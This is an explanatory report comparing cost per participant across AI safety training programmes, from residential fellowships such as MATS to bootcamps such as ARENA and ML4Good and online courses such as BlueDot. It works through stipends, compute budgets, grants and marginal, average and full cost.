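# What AI safety training costs per participant: residential fellowships, bootcamps, remote projects and online courses

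## Training formats and the meaning of cost per participant

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or systems pursuing unintended goals. Charities run much of the training outside universities, using donations. Their programmes last from about a week to more than a year with extensions, and most charge participants nothing. Donors cannot fund everything, so they want to know what each place costs and whether programmes with a low cost per place also produce researchers at a low cost.

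Programmes publish costs per participant, but they rarely count the same things. The formats also differ so much that a place on one is hardly the same product as a place on another.

### The four formats

A residential fellowship is a full-time research programme of about 10 to 13 weeks in one city, with a mentor and usually a living stipend. The most common example is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security). According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the Winter 2027 cohort will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. MATS pays for the stipend, travel, housing, office space, and weekday lunches and dinners, though participants may owe tax on the stipend in their home country. Each participant can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, an experienced researcher who usually works outside MATS. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS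 employee who helps when a project gets stuck. Participants carry out an independent research project, writing a plan for it midway through the programme and presenting the work at a symposium at the end.

For most of them that is not the end. MATS (2026) told applicants for its summer programme that about 75% of participants continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and that extensions make up roughly 60% of all the time participants spend at MATS. A cost for "one MATS fellow" that stops at week 12 therefore covers less than half of what MATS provides. Terms also change from cohort to cohort: for autumn 2026 MATS offered 10 weeks and a lower monthly stipend than it offers for the following winter. (MATS used to call its participants "scholars" and now mostly calls them "fellows".)

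Bootcamps teach skills in person over days or weeks, without a long research project. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the machine-learning engineering that much safety research needs. Its ninth round runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for safety organisations, and ARENA expected to take about 30 people. The first week is an optional review, so participants attend for four or five weeks. They spend most days programming in pairs on set exercises, with help from paid teaching assistants, and spend the last week on a small research project. ARENA pays for travel, visas, housing and meals but offers no stipend, so participants who take unpaid leave lose that income. Bootcamps differ in which expenses they cover. ML4Good provides teaching, housing and meals at its nine-day bootcamps in summer and autumn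 2026, but participants generally buy their own travel.

In a remote project programme, teams of largely unpaid participants work on a research project online and part-time. AI Safety Camp (2025) announced its eleventh edition as a three-month programme from January to April 2026. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 projects, and each team member had to work 10 hours a week and join weekly meetings. Participants don't relocate and can keep a job or continue a degree. They come away with a share in a finished or half-finished project, experience of trying research, and a presentation at a closing online conference, which Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* lists as the final event.

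A facilitated online course is the least demanding format. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free and takes 30 hours, over either six days or six weeks. In each of the six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call led by a facilitator. The course has no research project. BlueDot Impact gives certificates to people who complete its courses, runs an alumni network, and introduces promising participants to employers and fellowships. It lists MATS and ARENA among the programs its alumni go on to. This affects the later cost calculations, because one researcher may have taken a place on a course, a bootcamp and a fellowship.

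### What there is to pay for

The table sets out the main cost items and how each of the four programmes handles them.

| Item | MATS | ARENA | AI Safety Camp | BlueDot Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | programme pays | programme pays | participant's own | participant's own |
| Food | weekday lunch and dinner | all meals | participant's own | participant's own |
| Travel | programme pays | programme pays, with visa costs | none | none |
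| Stipend | yes | no | only if donations allow | no |
| Compute | budget with a ceiling | none announced | small budget per project | none |
| Office | Berkeley or London | desks at LISA | none | none |
| Staff | research and community managers, operations | organisers, teaching assistants | two or three organisers | facilitators, course staff |
| Mentors | outside researchers | guidance on the final project | research lead of each project | none |
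| Selection | forms, tests, references, interviews | form, coding test, interview | organisers vet projects, leads choose teams | application form |

Few programmes publish how a participant's cost divides among these items. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month residential programme held in Cape Town in early 2026, published its breakdown in a 2025 appeal to donors. The stipend made up 46% of the cost per participant, accommodation 10%, research managers' salaries 9%, travel 5%, meals 4%, a retreat 3%, and computing and office space 2% each. Another 8% went to a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money for a project, and 6% was a buffer. The rest was general overhead and memorabilia.

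On those shares, the costs of bringing people together in one place (housing, travel, meals, retreat and office) add up to 24%, about half the stipend's share. A programme in Cape Town would therefore save more by dropping stipends than by moving online. Rents are higher in Berkeley and London, so the balance may well be different there.

How compute is counted can make a large difference to the total, because programmes announce a ceiling rather than what participants spend. For technical tracks in Winter 2027, MATS advertises a monthly compute limit per participant of two and a half times the monthly stipend. Adding the full ceiling to the cost of a place will probably overstate it, but leaving compute out will understate it by an unknown amount.

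Selection is easy to leave out of the cost per participant because it happens before anyone arrives. The Cape Town fellowship had more than 1,000 applicants for at most 15 places, which meant reading more than 65 applications for each participant. Applicants spend time too. For its summer 2026 round, MATS estimated that the first form alone would take one to two hours.

The Cape Town budget has no line for mentors, although the fellowship matches participants with researchers at Google DeepMind, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Either the researchers or their employers donated that time, which would otherwise have gone to research.

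### Marginal, average and full cost

Three definitions keep these things apart.

- Marginal cost is what one more participant adds to a programme's spending.
- Average cost is a programme's total spending divided by its number of participants.
- Full cost is average cost plus what others bear, such as donated offices, mentors' time and participants' lost earnings.

A hypothetical fellowship with 40 participants spends $30,000 on each: a $15,000 stipend, $9,000 for housing, $4,000 for travel and meals, and $2,000 for computing. It also spends $800,000 on staff, an office and selection, which would be the same with 39 or 41 participants. The marginal cost of a participant is therefore $30,000. Total spending is 40 × $30,000 + $800,000 = $2,000,000, so the average cost is $50,000 per participant.

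The full cost also includes three things the fellowship does not pay for. Its landlord, a charity, charges $200,000 less than the market rent. Twenty mentors each give 80 unpaid hours, worth $100 an hour, or $160,000 in total. Each participant gives up $21,000 in wages but receives a $15,000 stipend, which leaves a loss of $6,000 per participant and $240,000 for the cohort. Counting the whole $21,000 would count the stipend twice. These three items total $600,000, or $15,000 per participant, which brings the full cost per participant to $65,000.

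| Measure | Calculation | Per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | items that grow with each participant | $30,000 |
| Average cost | $2,000,000 ÷ 40 | $50,000 |
| Full cost | ($2,000,000 + $600,000) ÷ 40 | $65,000 |

All three figures are correct, even though the lowest is less than half the highest. A donor who can fund one extra place needs the marginal figure, while a foundation deciding whether the fellowship should exist needs the average. Someone asking whether the whole field uses its people and money well needs the full cost.

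Marginal cost also depends on how many participants are added. The forty-first participant fits into the existing office and adds $30,000. Twenty more would not fit, and if they required extra managers and another floor at a total of $200,000, each would add $40,000. This complicates fundraising for programmes that want to grow, because the figure for one more place no longer holds when many donors each fund one.

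Full cost is the least certain of the three measures because it relies on guesses about what people would otherwise have earned or done. But it may also be the measure that most changes how expensive unpaid formats appear. A team member at AI Safety Camp who keeps to the schedule works about 130 hours over three months, and a measure that includes only the organisers' spending leaves out the value of those hours.

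Published figures do not always match any of the three definitions. On Manifund, a website where projects ask donors for money, MATS gave three figures for cohorts around 2024, ranging from $22,400 to $35,000 per participant. Even the highest figure left out staff time.

### Why a grant is not a cost

When a programme publishes no cost, dividing a grant by the number of places gives an unreliable estimate, because the grant may cover only part of the programme or may also pay for other things. In the invented example, if a foundation gave $1,000,000 and other donors made up the rest, dividing by the 40 places would give $25,000 a place, which is below even the marginal cost. If the foundation instead gave $5,000,000 for two cohorts and a new office, the same calculation would give $125,000 a place for the same fellowship.

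In June 2024, the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recorded $3,382,029 for two MATS cohorts in *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. Dividing that amount by the number of places in one cohort would roughly double the estimated cost per participant. The foundation also made separate grants of $2,321,550 for research projects during the winter 2024–2025 cohort, and leaving those out would make the estimate too low.

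Grants for a programme can also be recorded under another organisation's name. After a round of support in June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,641,368 for MATS to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that worked with MATS. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records another $245,000 for MATS, which went to the company Conjecture in April 2023. The foundation paid at least two organisations for the fourth cohort, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*. Searching the database for MATS as a recipient would miss some of this money.

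A grant to a programme's host can also cover part of the programme's cost. Open Philanthropy lists $1,647,005 in general support for LISA in 2025. If LISA charges ARENA less for its rooms than they cost, that grant covers some of ARENA's cost, and a search for grants to ARENA won't show it.

Other grants pay for no participants, or for future ones. On Manifund, MATS mentions a grant that covered 12 months of running costs but not another cohort. In late 2025 its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, asked for donations towards a third cohort each year, larger existing cohorts and a new residency for senior researchers. Such donations pay for places in later years, and part of the money goes to setup.

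A programme may also spend more than it raises. AI Safety Camp sought $40,000, about two thirds of its planned spending, for an eleventh edition with 25 projects. It expected to cover the rest with $21,000 left over from earlier camps. The $61,000 total would pay two organisers $30,500 each.

Dividing all the money an organisation has ever raised by the number of people it has trained risks the opposite error. BlueDot Impact reports that it has raised $71 million in total and trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. That works out to about $7,100 per person, but this is not the cost of a course place. The $71 million may include unspent money, and BlueDot Impact also gives out small grants, runs a programme for people starting new organisations and teaches biosecurity.

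### Who publishes the figures, and why

Most figures for cost per participant come from programmes asking for money on Manifund or in forum threads. A low figure helps them raise funds because it lets a donor feel that a modest gift pays for one participant. AI Safety Camp called itself "cost-efficient" several times in its appeal for the eleventh edition. It probably is cheap, but partly because its organisers accept low pay. The Cape Town fellowship presented itself as a "cost-effective alternative" to hubs in Britain and the United States.

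The numbers can still be accurate. A programme that promised places below its marginal cost would run out of money, which sets a rough lower limit on the figures it can quote. The fundraising motive is more apparent in the choice of measure. Kidd's appeal gives the cost of "each additional fellow", which is fair to tell a donor but is also the lowest figure it could honestly give. An appeal may also present its minimum budget first. For its twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp put basic operations at up to $126,000 and listed a reserve for longer-term planning as a second tier.

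Funders' databases record how much a foundation gave, to whom and when. Foundations have no particular reason to make a programme look cheap, but they seldom state how many places a grant was meant to fund.

Tax filings come closest to a record of actual spending. Tax-exempt charities in the United States generally have to file a public annual return showing total income, total expenses and the pay of senior staff. But the return covers a whole organisation over a financial year and appears many months later. A charity that runs two cohorts, a set of extensions and a seminar series reports them largely as one sum, and a programme under a fiscal sponsor may have no return of its own.

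## Costs quoted by residential fellowships in Berkeley and London

MATS appears to be the only large residential fellowship in Berkeley or London that has published a cost per participant. It has quoted donors five such costs, all in US dollars, and the highest is 82% above the lowest.

| Cohort | Quoted cost per participant | Type of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not specified (60 participants) | about $35,000 | one participant through the entire programme | everything except staff time |
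| Winter 2023–24 | $22,400 | extra participants, calculated afterwards | not stated |
| Summer 2024 | $24,400 | extra participants, estimated beforehand | not stated |
| Summer 2025 | $35,000 | extra participants, estimated beforehand | not stated |
| 2026 | $40,800 | extra participants, estimated beforehand | not stated |

MATS gave the first three figures on its Manifund page. Its co-executive director, Kidd, quoted the last two, $35,000 when he was raising money for summer 2025 and $40,800 in his late-2025 appeal.

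### From $35,000 to $22,400

The first figure is the closest of the five to an average cost, but it excludes staff time. MATS had eight full-time staff and ran two cohorts a year, the latest with 60 participants. Assuming that each employee cost $120,000 a year and both cohorts had 60 participants, staff would add $8,000 per participant (8 × $120,000 ÷ 120), bringing the total to about $43,000. This total still excludes mentors' time. According to MATS, participants' mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them, or 30 hours over the 10 weeks.

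MATS calculated the $22,400 figure after its winter 2023–24 cohort, when it told donors on Manifund that their money had paid for 8.5 extra places. This is a marginal cost, and it may be low because MATS used the whole of Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley, for offices and housing that winter. If MATS paid a single rent for the site, filling one more room would have added little to the bill.

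The stipend probably explains little of the change. MATS cut it from $40 to $30 an hour just before that cohort, but also lengthened the programme from 8 weeks to 10. For a 40-hour week, the total stipend per participant therefore fell by only $800, from $12,800 in summer 2023 to $12,000 in winter. At the old rate, it would have risen to $16,000.

MATS set the new rate at $4,800 a month after surveying its alumni. On average, they would have taken part for $2,160 a month, and 35% would have taken part for nothing. MATS calculated that $4,800 would have been enough for 85% of them. As MATS acknowledged, the survey probably understates what applicants need, because it left out people who had stayed away over the low stipend and because the alumni already knew how useful the programme had been to them. MATS had heard of one person who would have applied at a higher rate.

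MATS estimated that the $4,000 stipend cut made room for about 18 more participants, which is hard to reconcile with a cost of $22,400 per participant. The cohort had 63 participants, so it would have had 45 without the extra 18. Saving $4,000 on each of those 45 frees $180,000, enough to pay for eight places at $22,400 or 15 stipends of $12,000. The second figure is much closer to MATS's estimate, so MATS may have considered only its stipend budget.

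AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, paid the stipends as grants, while MATS provided the office and housing and reimbursed travel and computing. MATS described a similar arrangement for winter 2026, when AI Safety Support offered $14,400 for 12 weeks. The quotes probably include the stipend, because MATS listed stipends among the things that donations on Manifund would pay for. But the separate payment leaves some doubt, and if the quotes exclude the stipend, each place costs donors as a whole $12,000 to $15,000 more than the quote.

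Selection can also be expensive. Neel Nanda, a mentor who studies the internal workings of AI models, selected his participants through a month-long remote course in late 2023. MATS reported that 24 of his trainees received $4,800 each and that 10 went on to the main programme. The stipends came to $115,200, or about $11,500 for each person who went on. Most mentors used written questions and tests, which cost much less. MATS also bought programming tests from an outside company, but had only enough for 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants.

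### From $24,400 to $40,800

For summer 2024 the quote rose by $2,000. MATS gave no reason, but it may have been more cautious in a forecast than in a figure calculated afterwards. It also planned to hire three or four more research managers for that summer, but a quote for one extra place may not include their cost.

The largest increase came next, from $24,400 to $35,000. Kidd asked for money to include "additional interested mentors and scholars" at that price, but did not break the price down. For summer 2026, MATS offered each participant up to $12,000 of computing. If it had begun to count a budget of that size by 2025, compute could account for the whole $10,600 increase. The price might also have included some of the cost of supporting the additional mentors.

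The last increase, to $40,800, is easier to explain because the summer programme was due to grow from 10 weeks in 2025 (16 June to 22 August) to 12 weeks in 2026. The quoted cost per week fell slightly, from $3,500 to $3,400. However, Kidd gave a single figure for all of MATS's 2026 programmes, including an autumn cohort that turned out to last only 10 weeks.

For summer 2026, MATS announced a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 compute budget and housing in a private room, which allows a rough breakdown of costs. The breakdown for winter 2023–24 is less complete because MATS reimbursed computing costs without announcing a limit.

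| | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted cost | $22,400 | $40,800 |
| Stipend | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| Compute, if participants use all of it | not stated | $12,000 |
| Remainder | $10,400 | $13,800 |
| Remainder per week | $1,040 | $1,150 |

The table's figures are calculated as if both quotes include the stipend and the later one includes the full compute budget. If so, compute accounts for up to $12,000 of the $18,400 increase between the two cohorts. The rest of each quote, after the stipend and compute, has to cover a private room, catered meals, flights and any other per-participant costs, and this amount has barely changed per week.

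The remainder of $1,150 a week also looks too small to include much staff time or office rent, since a private room in Berkeley and two catered meals a day could use up most of it. If MATS expected participants to use only half of their compute, the remainder for summer 2026 would be $19,800, or $1,650 a week, which would leave more room for a share of the research managers' pay.

### What changed for winter 2027

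All five quotes predate a large increase in what MATS offers. For autumn 2026, MATS set the stipend at $5,000 a month and the compute budget at $8,000 a month. For winter 2027, it raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the compute budget for technical tracks to $16,000 a month. The compute budget for non-technical tracks stayed at $8,000 a month.

Twelve weeks is about 2.8 calendar months. Over that time the stipend comes to about $17,700, and the compute limit to about $22,200 on non-technical tracks and $44,300 on technical ones. The technical limit alone is more than the $40,800 that Kidd quoted for a whole place. (These totals would be about 8% higher if MATS counts four weeks as a month, as it did when it equated $4,800 a month with $30 an hour.)

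The cost of a place now depends mainly on how much of that compute participants use. The next table adds the new stipend and compute costs to the $13,800 left over from the summer 2026 quote, assuming that housing, meals, travel and other costs haven't changed.

| Share of compute limit used | Non-technical track | Technical track |
|---|---|---|
| None | $31,500 | $31,500 |
| Half | $42,600 | $53,700 |
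| All | $53,700 | $75,800 |

On a technical track, $40,800 would still be enough if participants used about a fifth of their compute limit. Some probably will use that little, because studying small models or writing mathematical theory takes far less computing than training models or running thousands of tests on a commercial one. But MATS doubled the limit only for technical tracks, which suggests that at least some technical participants had been running out. A donor who wants to fund a place in 2027 should treat $40,800 as out of date and ask MATS for average compute spending.

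The stipend increase has reversed the cut made in 2023. Assuming four 40-hour weeks to the month, $6,400 is again $40 an hour, the rate that MATS had judged higher than necessary. Prices and competition have both increased since then. MATS noted in its report on winter 2023–24 that Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, had adopted the same reduced rate of $30 an hour for its winter programmes, but Constellation now pays considerably more than MATS.

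### The extension

None of the five quotes mentions the extension. Until recently, other funders paid much of its cost. In winter 2023–24, participants who wanted to continue generally had to find their own grants, and MATS treated an outside grant as evidence that the research was worth continuing. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI and other technologies, gave grants to 30 of the 42 who applied. For the winter 2026 cohort, MATS still expected participants to raise funding for their housing, living costs and office rent.

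By summer 2026, MATS described the extension as fully funded, with a continuing stipend, compute, mentorship and research support for 6 to 12 months. If the stipend stayed at $5,000 a month, it would add $30,000 to $60,000 for each participant who continued. About three quarters do, so the average over everyone who starts MATS would be $22,500 to $45,000, excluding compute and office space. The extension stipends alone could cost as much as the 12-week programme.

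### Fellowships in London and Cambridge

The British fellowships usually give participants a lump sum and let them find their own housing. Their announcements describe stipends and benefits but not the cost per participant.

LASR Labs runs a 13-week programme at LISA in London. Participants in the winter 2027 cohort will receive £15,000 for living expenses, along with food, office space and flights. LASR Labs does not list housing or a compute budget, although participants write technical papers and presumably need some computing. Participants work in teams of three or four under one supervisor, so each hour of supervision serves several people, whereas most MATS participants have their own projects.

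The Pivotal Research Fellowship, also at LISA, is shorter. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) lists a stipend of £6,000 for nine weeks in summer 2026, or £8,000 for senior fellows, plus £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London. Pivotal also paid for travel, weekday meals and computing. The announcement gave no figure for computing, but Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* put it at £2,500 or more for the early 2026 cohort. At that rate, an ordinary fellow from outside London would cost at least £10,500 in stipend, housing support and computing, before travel, meals, desks and staff.

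Pivotal is unusual in accounting for applicants' time. It accepts about 3% of applicants, or roughly one for every 33 applications. It published a calculator that weighs the time spent applying against the chance of success, then shortened its main form to take under an hour. Applicants spend another 15 to 30 minutes on each mentor they apply to. Even if each applied to only one mentor, applicants would together spend up to about 50 hours for every place awarded, not counting interviews and work tasks.

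Outside London, ERA runs a 10-week fellowship in Cambridge. In winter 2027 it will pay fellows £10,000 and cover travel, visa support and meals during working hours. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* (Reuben, 2026) gives the same terms, and neither announcement lists accommodation.

ERA seems to have provided free accommodation in 2026. A secondhand listing, *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, describes an eight-week programme with accommodation included and a salary equivalent to £34,125 a year. That is £5,250 over eight weeks, or £656 a week, compared with £1,000 a week in 2027. If the newer announcements are complete, ERA has replaced free accommodation with an extra £344 a week. The weekly stipend is 52% higher, but participants may be no better off after paying rent.

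The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) trains researchers in policy. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lists the dates as 18 January to 9 April, about 12 weeks. Opportunities Corners' *GovAI Winter Fellowship 2027 in London, UK (Fully Funded)*, a secondhand listing, reports a £12,000 stipend plus travel, meals and office space, but does not mention housing.

### Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program

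Two programmes with a base in Berkeley pay higher stipends than MATS but do not list housing as a benefit. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lasts five months and provides a stipend of $8,400 a month and shared daily meals. For the cohort from September 2026 to February 2027, the *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* also provides up to $15,000 of compute a month. Over five months, a fellow in that stream could receive a $42,000 stipend and up to $75,000 of compute, for a total of up to $117,000.

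A place in Astra's strategy and governance stream should cost far less. Constellation offers the same stipend plus $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences, a total of $44,000, and lists no compute budget. Two participants in the same office for the same five months may therefore differ in cost by as much as $73,000, so an average for the whole fellowship is of little use to someone who wants to fund one stream.

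The AI company Anthropic pays the most. For cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered fellows in the United States $3,850 a week for four months, or about $66,700 in total. Compute, at about $15,000 a month, would add about $60,000. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so they must already have the right to work in the country where they take part.

Anthropic's programme is a poor guide to what a charity has to spend. The company wants to recruit some of the fellows, and it told applicants that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. It probably sets the stipend with engineers' salaries in mind. The programme also shares costs with Constellation, which manages applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace, so part of the spending on an Anthropic fellow may appear in Constellation's accounts.

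### Is London cheaper?

The programmes last from nine weeks to five months, so it is easier to compare their stipends by the week.

| Programme | Location | Stipend per week | Housing | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | Berkeley or London | $1,480 | provided | up to $8,000 or $16,000 a month |
| Astra, from September 2026 | mainly Berkeley | $1,940 | none listed | up to $15,000 a month, empirical stream |
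| Anthropic Fellows, mid-2026 | Berkeley, London or remote | $3,850 or £2,310 | none listed | about $15,000 a month |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | London | £1,150 | none listed | none listed |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | London | £670 or £890 | £2,000 for non-Londoners | provided, amount not stated |
| ERA, winter 2027 | Cambridge | £1,000 | none listed | none listed |
| GovAI, winter 2027 | London | £1,000 | none listed | none listed |

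At an assumed rate of $1.35 to the pound, LASR Labs pays participants about $1,560 a week, slightly more than MATS, but they have to pay London rents out of that. LASR Labs' £15,000 for the full programme is about $20,250, while MATS's stipend plus the $13,800 for housing and other costs comes to $31,500, excluding computing. The real difference is smaller than $11,250 because LASR Labs separately pays for food, office space and flights. A place at LASR Labs is probably still cheaper than one at MATS.

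Computing affects cost more than the city does. In early 2026, Pivotal offered £2,500 for computing over nine weeks, or about $3,400 at the same exchange rate. A MATS participant on a technical track can use almost five times as much in one month. The gap in actual spending may be narrower, because Pivotal's figure is a minimum and the program also takes people who work on policy.

Two programmes take people in both cities, so their costs can be compared more directly. Anthropic pays £2,310 a week in London and $3,850 in the United States. Those would be equal at $1.67 to the pound, and at $1.35 the London stipend is 19% lower. MATS announced the same stipend and compute limits for both cities. If it spends the same on stipends and compute in each, moving a place from Berkeley to London can save only on housing, food, travel and whatever else the $13,800 covers. Even if those items cost a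 quarter less in London, the saving would be about $3,450, or 8% of the $40,800 quote.

Programmes elsewhere in the United States can also be cheaper than MATS. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's nine-week fellowship in Massachusetts offered a $10,000 stipend, up to $10,000 of compute, weekday meals and free housing for people from outside the area, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. The stipend came to about $1,110 a week, 11% less than MATS paid that summer.

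Stipends have risen quickly in Britain too. LASR Labs paid a stipend of £11,000 for its summer 2026 cohort (Nawab 2026, *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*) and will pay 36% more for a programme of the same length the following winter. Pivotal offered £5,000 in summer 2025 (Pivotal, *Applications Open*) and at least £6,000 a year later. Even a year-old cost estimate for either programme will probably be too low.

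## Grants and spending per place at short bootcamps

Bootcamps cost donors far less per participant than residential fellowships, mostly because they are shorter and usually pay no stipend. ARENA, the engineering bootcamp in London, has probably cost its main funder between £7,500 and £10,000 per participant. ML4Good's eight-to-ten-day camps cost about €1,500 per participant. TARA, which teaches part of ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays in participants' home cities, reported a cost of A$899 per participant, excluding its organisers' pay.

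The three figures differ in reliability. TARA published its total spending, while ML4Good's figure is an average that a staff member gave in an interview. ARENA does not appear to have published a cost, so its figure is grants divided by participants.

### ARENA

Open Philanthropy gave £245,895 for ARENA's fourth round, according to a reader's comment on ARENA's report about the round. That is about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants. In the same discussion, ARENA described its marginal cost as relatively low because it pays only for travel and accommodation, not a stipend, but it did not give an amount.

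The £7,450 is closer to an average cost than a marginal one. If travel, a room and meals cost £4,000 per participant (an assumption), the other £3,450, or about £114,000 across the cohort, would have paid for teaching assistants, organisers and desks. One more participant would then have cost ARENA about £4,000, little more than half the average.

The grant may not match the fourth round exactly. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) lists the money as support for ARENA and doesn't give a number of rounds or participants. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024), from a foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, dates the award to July 2024. The next grant came in January 2025 and seems to have paid for the fifth round onwards, so the 2024 money probably went mostly to the fourth. But ARENA may also have had money left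 from a November 2023 grant.

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists the January 2025 grant to ARENA at £817,200. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists it at £845,790, after a revision in May 2025. ARENA called its seventh round, held in January and February 2026, "arguably the most successful of our 2025 grant period" and compared it with the fifth and sixth, so the grant probably paid for all three rounds. The sixth round had 27 participants and the seventh had 29, and the table assumes 28 for the fifth.

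| Grant | Rounds probably covered | Participants | Grant per round | Grant per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, £245,895 | fourth | 33 | £245,895 | £7,450 |
| January 2025, £845,790 | fifth to seventh | about 84 | £281,930 | £10,070 |

The later figure would range from £9,500 if the fifth round had 33 participants to £10,440 if it had 25. Based on the table's numbers, the cost per participant rose by 35%. Slightly more than half of that increase came from smaller cohorts, and the grant per round rose by only 15%.

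Cohorts can shrink after ARENA has made its offers. ARENA selected 35 people for its eighth round, in May and June 2026, but eight could not come, leaving 27. For the seventh, nine of the 34 people selected dropped out before the start, and ARENA replaced four of them with people who had impressed it in earlier rounds. If a round has £114,000 of fixed costs, starting with 27 participants instead of 30 raises the average cost per participant by about £420.

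Housing may also become more expensive. For the seventh round, ARENA housed everyone in one building near the LISA office, which cost slightly more than booking separate Airbnb flats, as it had done before. For the eighth, it used a building in Canary Wharf that was 40 minutes from the office and had no air conditioning during several heatwaves. ARENA now wants housing closer to the office, with air conditioning for summer rounds. It also noted that summer demand for group accommodation in London can raise prices, so a place on a summer round probably costs more than one on a winter round.

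Open Philanthropy split its support for an earlier ARENA round between two organisations, as it did for MATS. It gave $223,569 to Conjecture, which hosted the programme, and $146,165 to AI Safety Support. The total, $369,734, is higher than the 2024 grant, which Open Philanthropy valued at $318,272, so ARENA's costs may not have risen steadily.

ARENA thanked Coefficient Giving for its support for 2026 but did not give the amount. Its terms have not changed much, so about £10,000 per participant is the best recent estimate of what ARENA costs its funder. That figure excludes any discount on desks at LISA and the time applicants spend. ARENA expected its latest application form to take up to 90 minutes. If the eighth round's form took as long, its 571 applicants spent up to 32 hours on forms for each participant who started, before any coding tests or interviews.

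### ML4Good

Carolina Oliveira, who then worked at ML4Good, gave the cost of its camps in an interview with Gergő Gaspar, probably in 2025. An average camp for about 20 people cost about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant. ML4Good had run an eight-day camp for 20 people for as little as €22,000, or €1,100 each.

The most expensive camp she mentioned cost about €40,000 for 26 participants, or €1,540 each, only slightly more than the average. ML4Good had planned for 30 participants. The same spending would then have come to €1,330 each, so the four unfilled places raised the cost per participant by about 15%.

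ML4Good's largest expense was staff, who included teachers, teaching assistants and sometimes a chef. Each camp had at least one teacher and two to four assistants, depending partly on their experience. Venues were the second-largest expense and varied more by country, with high rents in Britain and much lower costs in Brazil and Colombia. ML4Good spent little on travel because it ran regional camps and limited travel support to €180 per participant. ARENA pays all travel expenses, and its eighth round had participants from as far away as India and Argentina.

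Oliveira did not say whether the €30,000 included a share of the salaries of ML4Good's central staff. The organisation had two full-time employees and was running 12 camps that year, with contractors doing the rest of the work. If the salaries were not included, and each employee cost €50,000 a year, they would add about €420 per participant, for a total of €1,920.

The grants help check this estimate, although Open Philanthropy does not state how many camps they funded. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records £114,504 in January 2025 for in-person bootcamps. At an assumed €1.20 to the pound, that would pay for four or five average camps. Spread over all 240 participants at the 12 camps, it would come to £477 per participant, little more than a third of what ML4Good said it spent.

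A later grant from Good Ventures, listed at £709,496 over two years, fits the interview better. If ML4Good continued to run 12 camps a year with 20 people each, the grant would come to about £1,480 (€1,770) per participant. That is between the €1,500 Oliveira gave and the €1,920 estimate that includes central staff, so the grant may cover nearly everything ML4Good spends.

Two older grants suggest higher costs. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp* records €37,098 for a 10-day camp in 2023, and its *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024* records €53,000 for another the next year. With 20 participants at each camp, these grants would come to about €1,850 and €2,650 per participant. The 2024 grant is larger than the €40,000 that Oliveira gave as the historical high. The German organisers may not have spent the whole grant, or they may have paid themselves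 from money that ML4Good's own average leaves out. Oliveira thought that camps had probably cost more when ML4Good organised them one at a time.

ML4Good costs less than ARENA but doesn't provide the same training. Oliveira described ARENA as "extremely technical" and ML4Good as more focused on AI safety in general. ML4Good teaches some coding, partly from ARENA's exercises, but in about a quarter of the time.

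### Teaching without relocation

TARA (Technical Alignment Research Accelerator) shows more directly how much a programme can save when participants live at home, because it uses ARENA's material. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants spent 14 Saturdays programming in pairs, with help from a remote teaching assistant. They also studied for an average of nearly three and a half hours during the week, excluding the final project phase.

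In *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Yanni Kyriacos asked donors for US$14,901 for 25 participants, or $596 each. Teaching assistants made up 40% of the budget, room hire 23%, food 21% and computing credits 16%. Kidd of MATS, who was an unpaid adviser to Kyriacos's organisation, funded the whole project. He put the cost at $459 to $596 per participant, depending on whether TARA could find free rooms.

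Kyriacos had considered an intensive bootcamp like ARENA, but he estimated that flying and housing participants would increase the budget 5 to 10 times. The total would have been about $3,000 to $6,000 per participant, including roughly $2,400 to $5,400 for relocation (about £1,800 to £4,000 at $1.35 to the pound). Relocation alone would have been between a quarter and a half of what ARENA's fourth round cost per participant.

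Removing relocation probably doesn't explain all of the difference between ARENA and TARA. Even with flights and housing, Kyriacos's version would have cost at most about £4,400 per participant, compared with £7,450 for ARENA. Housing in London would cost ARENA more than he allowed, but ARENA also has two organisers and a larger teaching team. For the 29 participants in its seventh round, it had a head teaching assistant and five others who took turns.

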